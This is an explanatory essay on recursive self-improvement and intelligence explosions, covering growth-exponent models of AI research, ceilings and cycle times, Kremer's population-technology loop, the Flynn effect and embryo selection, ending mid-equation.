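# Recursive self-improvement: the feedback loop between intelligence and technology, and the gaps in intelligence it could produce

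## What the feedback loop is

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system uses its abilities to improve itself or build a successor, and the improved system or successor then does the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), described this loop in a short talk with a copyright date of 2007, originally titled *5-Minute Singularity Intro*. "Intelligence is the source of technology," he wrote, so a technology that improves intelligence "closes the loop". His first example is a brain-computer interface. People who think better with the device would design a better one, and its users would design a better one still. He thought the purest case would be an AI rewriting its own source code.

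Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that even a small improvement in intelligence sets off an acceleration, much as a pen balanced on its end falls the rest of the way once it tilts. The existence of a loop does not imply this, because each gain can be smaller than the one before, until improvement nearly stops.

### Good's argument

Yudkowsky credited the idea to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined educating a machine as gifted as Newton, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

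The version that people still quote is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. As a list of numbered statements it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
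4. Each better machine is also a better designer, and its next improvement is at least proportionate to the last.
5. An "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument does not work without statement 4, but he left it out and went straight from statement 3 to statement 5, with the word "unquestionably" in between.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step, which he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the fiftieth is about 117 times as intelligent as the starting point. But the thesis could fail even if every machine designs a better one. Chalmers's example is gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, in which case the total gain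 never exceeds about 21%. He also allows that intelligence may have an upper limit, or that the more intelligent system may not be the better designer.

Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He suggests that Alan Turing's advantage over an average person in design ability was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design what he designed. Both replies seem right, and they remove the support for the thesis without showing it to be false. Thorstad's positive case against it relies on other fields of research, where good ideas have become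 harder to find.

### One trip round the loop

Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability, provided that having more of it makes one better at creating systems that have it. The argument therefore doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. In AI development, the ability that matters is skill at AI research.

Suppose an AI system has some of that skill. It proposes a change to the way a company trains its models, writes the code and tests the change in small experiments. The change works, and training now needs half as much computation to reach the same performance. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a given level of AI performance requires, has doubled. The company trains its next model on the same chips for the same number of weeks, and the result is as good as if it had used twice the computation with the old method. Researchers use the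 term effective compute for physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. More effective compute produces a model that is more capable, including at AI research, and that model then searches for the next algorithmic improvement.

Efficiency gains of this kind have been large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Human researchers did nearly all of the work for most of that period.

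Any link in the chain can be weak. A skilled AI researcher may still have to wait for chips to run its experiments, and a better algorithm may improve some abilities without improving research skill. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link makes the whole loop weak. The model also includes a second, shorter loop from algorithms to algorithms, in which past discoveries make the next one easier or harder to find for both human and machine researchers.

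### Software, chip design and chip production

Better algorithms are only one way for AI to improve AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops.

The software loop extends the one just described to include training data that AI systems generate and adjustments developers make to a model after its main training. Its main delay is training a new frontier model, which took about three months when the paper appeared in March 2025. Adjustments after training take much less time.

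In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips; TSMC, which makes them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Better chips give AI more computation. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks but needs many months to produce enough chips to matter. Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue growth that it would take about twelve months to print as many chips as already exist.

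The chip production loop is the slowest because a new chip factory takes years to build. In this loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, and the additional chips are used to train AI systems that design better robots.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip design, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual and AI companies have all the data on it, whereas much of the knowledge in chip design passes from master to apprentice, and chip production needs advanced robotics. The delays in these loops may also shrink as AI speeds up other work, including building factories. If the software loop slows to a stop, the two hardware loops could still sustain progress, though more gradually.

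### What the term covers

Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on how the term is defined. In a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham distinguish three current uses. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback in which the abilities of AI models help improve AI models. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use it only for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

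*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, gives the phrase a narrower meaning, holding that it originally referred to one AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on and that AI systems doing research on other AI systems is importantly different.

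The loosest definition makes it easy to say that recursive self-improvement is under way, but this tells us little because, as Cunningham and colleagues remark, almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement. The strictest definition requires full automation, which implies nothing about pace. A laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down because each discovery was harder than the last. Progress could also start to accelerate while people are still doing some of the work.

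It is therefore better to distinguish between the loop, its automation and its acceleration. Recursive self-improvement here means the loop, at any strength, with or without people in it. Self-sustaining acceleration, a term from Cunningham and colleagues, means that the growth rate of capability rises even though outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing hardware, do not grow. An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth to infinity in finite time, which is much more extreme than what Good meant.

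### Gain, cycle time and ceiling

How far and how fast a feedback loop raises capability depends on the gain from each cycle, the time each cycle takes and the ceiling at which improvement stops. A loop with small gains can outpace one with large gains if its cycles are short enough. For example, a loop that adds 10% to capability every three months multiplies it by about 3.1 in three years, more than a loop that doubles it once in that time.

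The length of a cycle can also change. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky imagined human-level AI systems that double the speed of computers after two years of work. Running on the faster computers, they take one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that, so the infinite series is over within four years. Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete. It assumes that a cycle consists only of thinking, but a researcher who thinks faster must still wait just as long for a training run to finish. Davidson and colleagues consider a leap from human level to superintelligence within days very unlikely because of the length of training runs and shortages of computing power.

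In 1962, Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling. If it did have one, he added, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold, before reaching physical limits (the figure in their paper's summary is 13). About five of the 12 would bring AI training down to the amount of computation a human brain performs while learning, and the other seven would make training more efficient than the brain. Better chip technology might add six orders of magnitude, and producing more chips might add another five using the energy available on Earth.

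These are guesses with very wide margins, as the authors admit. By the paper's conversion, a trillionfold increase in effective compute amounts to only four jumps in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because each jump takes a thousandfold increase. Single components can have much lower ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these programs already reach 50% of the possible efficiency, research can at most double their efficiency.

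### What an intelligence gap consists of

If the feedback loop runs for some minds and not for others, their cognitive capabilities will diverge. The resulting difference between two minds or groups is an intelligence gap. It can be a difference in speed of thought, number of minds or quality of thought.

Gaps in intelligence can be gaps in speed, number or quality. Two accountants may arrive at the same correct tax return, one in an hour and the other in a day, because they differ in speed. Thirty people searching a wood for a lost dog will cover more ground in an afternoon than one person with equally sharp eyes, because there are more of them. A gap in quality can remain even when the weaker side has more time and more people. A beginner at chess who may think for a week about every move will still lose to a grandmaster who answers within seconds, and bringing along twenty other beginners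 hardly helps.

Chalmers does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. He defines superintelligence by quality, as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Other definitions rely on speed and number. Cunningham's survey includes one from 2025 by Davidson and Tom Houlden, in which an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think at 30 times human speed. The company would then do 900 times as much thinking per day with no gap in quality. It might not make 900 times as much progress, because some experiments cannot be sped up and some work cannot be divided into 30 parts.

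With more chips, a company can increase the number of AIs by running more copies of the model it already has, but improving their quality takes a better model. People have long expected machines to have their clearest lead in speed, and Good predicted electronic components "some million times as fast as a neuron", although a fast component does not by itself make a fast thinker. He also thought machines would have an advantage in working together, because members of a human committee have to communicate through speech, which is slow, whereas machines could link up closely enough to act as one.

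## When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A feedback loop speeds up if each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, and it fades if each doubling takes more. Many mathematical models of recursive self-improvement express the difference in one equation:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

Here A is the capability of the AI systems and k is a constant that sets the starting pace. The growth exponent r measures how strongly current capability affects the pace of further improvement. If r is 0, capability has no effect on the pace, and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, the pace is proportional to A, which gives exponential growth, like money earning compound interest. Growth is faster than a straight line but slower than exponential if r is between 0 and 1, and faster than exponential if r is above 1.

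Suppose the first doubling takes one year. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it, because it requires twice as large an increase and the rate of increase is 2^r times as high.

| Growth exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total | Twenty doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 3.5 years | 20.2 years | 101 years |
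| 1 | equally long | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years, when capability in the model becomes infinite. At r = 0.8, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In Chalmers's example, each gain is half the previous one, so growth levels off at a fixed total. No value of r produces that result here, so the model needs an added ceiling for growth to end.

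*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes three positions that correspond roughly to an exponent below, near and above 1. The case for a "fizzle" is that most interesting problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for each further step in performance, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would get little more done than one. The case for slow "combustion" is that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even with billions of intelligent people reinvesting their discoveries. Yudkowsky defends the "explosion", arguing that an AI could reinvest its discoveries in a larger or faster brain, which people have never been able to do. He had no measured exponent for any of the three positions, and he called for formal models that historical evidence could prove wrong.

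### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models take their exponent from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how it applies to AI. Jones's equation is:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In this equation A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each.

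The power λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers working at the same time usually make less than twice as much progress, because some do the same work and all have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by about 52%.

The power β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, that percentage falls by about 24% each time technology doubles. A fixed number of researchers therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. According to Jones, economies have sustained it because better technology also allowed the population to grow, and with it the number of researchers.

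Now let AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of AI labour is then computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in the place of L gives:

rate of improvement = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays the same, δ × C^λ is constant, and the equation reduces to the one at the start of this section, with r = 1 + λ − β.

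The exponent r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, but ideas also get harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the growth rate rises by about 15% per doubling, and r is 1.2. If β is 0.8 instead, the growth rate falls by about 13% per doubling, and r is 0.8. A difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find is therefore enough to produce both the fast and slow rows of the table.

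Economists usually state the same condition as a ratio. The return to research, λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Like the exponent, it is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. But the return does not determine how quickly growth accelerates. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the return is 1.5, the same as for 0.6 and 0.4, but the exponent is only 1.1 and the model takes 15 years to reach infinity instead of 7.7.

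Larger exponents give earlier dates. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use an exponent of 1.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Their equation reaches infinity in less than 17 months. They offer this as an illustration and warn against reading it as a forecast.

### Is AI labour just efficiency times computing power?

The derivation assumes that better algorithms are equivalent to more researchers of the same kind. Ord remarks that this makes it a model of a labour explosion, since the researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also put some effort into making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would where that was more effective.

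The assumption can also make the loop look too strong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that if numbers could always make up for ability, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. Its model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks that AI already does. More efficient algorithms would then give a company more AI workers for the tasks it has already automated, but people would still have to do the rest.

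In Cunningham and colleagues' model, growth accelerates if the strengths of the separate feedback loops add up to more than 1. In Jones's terms, the direct loop from algorithms to algorithms contributes 1 − β, and the loop through AI labour contributes λ, provided that doubling efficiency doubles the useful labour. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the sum is 1.2. If doubling efficiency adds only 41% to the useful labour, which is a link of strength 0.5, the second loop contributes 0.3 instead of 0.6. The sum then drops to 0.9, and the feedback fades.

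The links can also weaken over time. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of human labour, of data, and of computing power for training, for experiments and for running the AI researchers. A shortage matters most when nothing else can replace the scarce input. If experiments need chips and the number of chips is fixed, each additional AI researcher adds less than the one before. Growth may therefore accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, growth has not yet become self-sustaining.

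### Loops through money and hardware

So far we have assumed that computing power stays the same. In reality, a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips, and AI can help design the chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes faster than exponential if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even when no single loop would be strong enough alone.

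A simplified calculation shows why. In the fading case, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8. Suppose that every time algorithms double in efficiency, higher revenue and better chips also raise computing power by 26%, which is a third of a doubling. AI labour then grows by one and a third doublings. Multiplying that by λ gives 0.8, which equals β, so the extra labour exactly offsets the effect of ideas getting harder to find, and the exponent is 1. If computing power rises by more than 26%, growth accelerates.

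In one paper's simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. The paper also reports that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and people disagree about whether AI can take over the remaining tasks quickly.

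Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, chip technology about 65% and chip production about 80%. These are rough judgements backed by qualitative arguments. The slower the loop, the more likely it is to sustain acceleration. The simplified calculation above leaves out the delays in the slower loops, because its additional chips arrive as soon as the algorithms improve.

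### Real loops run in steps

All of these equations treat feedback as continuous, so even the smallest gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately, with no delay for writing code, running tests or training a new model. Ord objects that real loops run in steps, and that growth to infinity is much harder to achieve in a model that includes those steps. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity.

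With an exponent of 2, a starting capability of 1 and an initial pace of 1 per year, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If the AI systems can instead put their gains to use only once a year, each step adds A² to A, and capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite on every date.

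Capability can still grow to infinity in a finite time if the cycles get shorter. Ord proves that this happens when capability eventually passes every finite level and the cycle times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2 years. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their sum grows without limit.

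Two of Ord's examples show that the size of the gains hardly matters for this result. In one, the nth cycle takes 1/n as long as the first and multiplies A by 2^A, but A never reaches infinity. In the other, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity.

However, whether a curve has a vertical asymptote is a poor guide to how dangerous or useful the growth would be over the range that people care about. If the first cycle takes a year and A starts at 1, the loop that never reaches infinity has a capability with 620 digits after about two years. The loop that does reach infinity takes about a century to get there, and a year before then its capability is still below 500.

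### Solomonoff's four years and the shortest possible cycle

Ord traces the series of ever quicker doublings that Yudkowsky described in 1996 to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work that was doubling computing speed about every two years. His cycle times are the same as Yudkowsky's, 2 + 1 + 1/2 and so on, which add up to 4 years.

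Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if speed does not double with each one. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

Solomonoff's model meets Ord's conditions because the cycle time halves at each step, but the halving has to continue forever. After ten halvings, a two-year cycle would last less than a day, and someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time. Ord adds that past improvements in chips needed ever more researchers and capital, which the model leaves out.

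He thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the method used to print the finest chips might take decades, and developing a better way to train a model might take months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) within seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and a model that keeps redesigning its scaffold would soon run out of improvements.

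With a minimum cycle time, growth in the earlier example eventually becomes exponential instead of reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose that every cycle doubles A, that the cycles shorten as they do at r = 1.2, and that no cycle can take less than six months. The first cycle takes a year, the second about ten and a half months, and the sixth and all later cycles six months each. Ten doublings take 6.4 years instead of 5.8. After 7.7 years, when the continuous model reaches infinity, capability has doubled only twelve times, to about 4,000 times its starting level, and it continues to quadruple every year.

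This result depends on each cycle multiplying capability by the same factor. If the factor itself increases, growth can stay faster than exponential even if the cycles stop getting shorter. In the delayed-feedback models of Li and colleagues, any fixed delay between an improvement and its use prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time, but with a return to research above 1, the number of doublings per delay period keeps increasing. Ord considers a constant factor "quite plausible", but nobody has shown that it is the right assumption. Whether the factor is constant or increasing makes an enormous difference after ten or twenty cycles.

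Cycle time also matters when growth is nowhere near infinite. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It took that long because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

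Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out a similar limit for AI research. He defines a reproduction number that compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder further progress becomes. In Jones's equation, this number is λ/β. When it is above 1, an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. More research spending speeds up this growth, but only up to a limit. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an advantage can grow by at most about 50% every six months.

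The reproduction number can be higher for an industry than for any company in it, because companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, so an improvement would die out within either one. If each also gains 0.4 from improvements at the other, the reproduction number for the pair is 1.1, and improvements grow as they pass back and forth. Burtsev's model is therefore a reason to look for the loop across laboratories as well as inside each one.

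Slower growth could still do harm. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation also assumes that every doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same percentage, however many researchers there already are. With λ at 0.6, that percentage is 52%. Going from a thousand AI researchers to a billion takes twenty doublings, so it would speed up research about 4,000 times.

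In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that adding researchers cannot speed up research without limit. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that writes the same paper as the first adds no knowledge. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

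He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. One example would be an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Another is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together.

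The outcome depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the conventional result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

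Such limits are likely in AI research for two reasons. First, training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations, each of which has to wait for the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment takes just as long until the chips get faster. Second, a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on which directions to pursue.

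Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records. He thinks this could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for instance if each system gets better at choosing which ideas to try. At present, though, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

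If algorithmic efficiency has historically grown more slowly than the research effort behind it, AI labour on fixed inputs will not produce an explosion in either Trammell's model or the conventional one. If efficiency has grown faster, the conventional model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, which researchers have barely studied. Trammell proposes giving the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that number.

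### Ceilings and the S-shaped curve

A model that reaches infinity on a particular date must stop matching reality before then. Li and colleagues recall a well-known case from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve with an exponent above 1 to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite capability. Supporters of these models claim only that the curve may fit well over some important range.

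Some of the possible ceilings Ord lists are very high. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict every chaotic system. It would also have limited resources, since the solar system has one star and expansion beyond it would be slow.

Other ceilings could be much lower. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far less capable than another design using the same computing power. Training data may lack the information needed for certain skills, especially knowledge that people do not put into words. The first AI system in the chain may also have weaknesses that stop the process before it reaches any of these limits. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels, and either could end far short of perfect rationality.

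The usual equation for growth with a ceiling subtracts a term that is negligible at first and dominates later:

rate of improvement = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. The result is an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential, is steepest when A reaches half of K, and then flattens. Ord expects an intelligence explosion to look roughly like this, but with a stretch near the beginning when the growth rate itself rises. Progress is exponential while people do the research. Its growth rate rises while AI shortens the cycles. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again at a higher rate, and it levels off near the ceiling.

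The minimum cycle time can matter far more than the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is a trillion times the starting level, or about forty doublings, which is Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's rough estimate for better software. In the continuous model with r = 1.2, capability reaches this ceiling only eleven days before it would have become infinite without a ceiling. With a minimum of six months per cycle, the same forty doublings take more than 21 years.

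A ceiling may also be specific to one method. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as a method approaches its limit, until the reproduction number drops below 1 and improvements begin to die out. A new architecture or scientific discovery can then raise the limit and start the process again.

### Why a measurement today cannot settle the outcome

Even if researchers could measure today's growth exponent perfectly and found it to be 1.2, they would not know whether growth would keep accelerating, because the exponent describes only the range of capability over which they measured it. Ord explains that growth to infinity depends on the whole curve. Slow improvement can come before much faster improvement, and acceleration can come before a plateau. He counts an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it.

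Rising growth rates do not show that capability will reach infinity in a finite time. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date. A ceiling is also very hard to notice while capability is far below it. On the S-shaped curve, a system at 1% of its ceiling grows 99% as fast as it would with no ceiling, and no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect that difference.

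Small errors in the exponent matter most near the threshold of 1. In the example where the first doubling takes one year, an exponent of 1.2 leads to infinity in 7.7 years, an exponent of 1.01 does so in about 145 years, and an exponent of 0.99 never does. Available measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish the last two. Burtsev adds that a loop may cross the threshold without any visible change, because improvements at first grow only slightly from one cycle to the next. Rapid progress can also come from adding chips and people while the loop remains too weak to sustain it.

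Li and colleagues calculate how long it would take to notice acceleration under ideal conditions. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. The observer sees every one, knows the starting rate, and only has to decide whether the rate is constant or rises by a known amount. If each improvement adds 10% to capability and the exponent is 1.2, their formula shows that the observer needs about 45 improvements to decide at a 5% error level. By then, capability would be about 70 times its starting level, and more than half of the 7.7 years would be over. Real observers see papers, experiments and new models, many of them unverified, and do not know how many improvements each one contains.

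## Feedback between technology and human intelligence

The history of the human population is the longest record of an accelerating feedback loop. More people produce more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. This loop increases the number of minds without making any of them more able. The economist Michael Kremer modeled it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and tested the model against population estimates covering a million years.

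### A million years of population growth

An invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. Kremer therefore assumes that if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the population. He also assumes that for most of history the available technology limited how many people could live, so that any rise in output soon led to more people and not to richer ones. Together these assumptions give:

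population growth rate = k × population

The number of people added each year is then proportional to the square of the population, so the growth exponent r defined earlier is 2, above the threshold of 1.

Kremer estimates that the human population grew from 125,000 early humans a million years ago to 5.3 billion people in 1990. Some of his estimates appear below, with the doubling time that each growth rate implies.

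| Year | Population | Growth per year until the next estimate | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,400 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year. A straight line passing almost exactly through zero accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The share falls to 62% if longer periods get more weight, which Kremer prefers because their averages are less noisy. When he estimated the power of population in the equation instead of assuming it was 1, he got values between about 0.9 and 1.4, which correspond to a growth exponent between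 1.9 and 2.4.

The early population figures are little more than educated guesses from archaeology. Kremer replies that growth in prehistory was so slow that even a large proportional error is tiny in absolute terms, and that random errors in the figures would tend to hide the pattern. A harder problem is that other things also changed as the population grew. For example, technology could have sped up because inventors came to keep more of what their inventions earned.

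Kremer therefore looked for regions that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. Larger regions started with more people, so the model predicts they would be further ahead by 1500, just after Columbus's voyage. As predicted, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, and then by Australia. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If population made no difference, the chance of five regions falling in exactly this order would be 1 in 120.

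But five regions is a small sample, and they differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could farm. The model predicts the size of the differences in population density less well. When Kremer sets it to match the Old World, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, while his estimate of the actual density is 0.36.

### Why the population loop broke

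Population growth slowed after the 1960s even though the population kept rising. The growth rate fell from 2.0% a year in that decade to 1.8% in the 1980s, when Kremer's line implies about 2.3%. The break is clear only in the test that gives every period equal weight, because two decades count for little in the weighted version. Kremer still considers the change real because rising incomes, not a war or an epidemic, caused the slowdown.

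In the fuller version of his model, population growth has a maximum rate. Technology eventually improves faster than that, so output per person rises, and above a certain income people have fewer children as they get richer. Extra output then stops leading to extra people, which the loop depended on. If the number of researchers also stops growing, Jones's equation implies that technological progress will slow.

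Kremer's history is good evidence that a loop between technology and the number of minds can accelerate for a very long time. It is also a reason not to extrapolate the curve, because growth that had long fitted the model eventually changed the behaviour the model relied on.

### Schooling and rising test scores

Technology and social change might also raise each person's ability. The best-known evidence is the Flynn effect, the rise in intelligence test scores during the twentieth century. Scores are usually given as an intelligence quotient (IQ), on a scale where the average is 100 and about two thirds of people are within 15 points of it. *SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, puts the rise at about 3 points per decade for much of the century and adds that it may be ending. The records include Polish teenagers and Norwegian military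 conscripts.

These studies measured how well people answered test questions, not how well they invent things. Longer schooling is one plausible cause of the rise, and schools give pupils a lot of practice with abstract problems like those on the tests, so some of the gain may be skill at taking tests.

A gain of 3 IQ points per decade over seven decades would raise the average by 21 points. The share of people above what used to be an IQ of 145 would then rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 18. If the whole gain were in inventive ability, such exceptional talent would have become about forty times as common, which is hard to believe. A smaller real gain is possible, but counting inventions is not enough to show whether it happened, because ideas may have become harder to find over the same period.

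Schooling contributes more clearly to the loop by increasing the number of researchers. Even a gifted child must learn mathematics before she can design a computer.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Embryo selection acts on the genetic part of ability. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over picking one at random is:

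expected gain = selection intensity × spread among siblings × within-family accuracy

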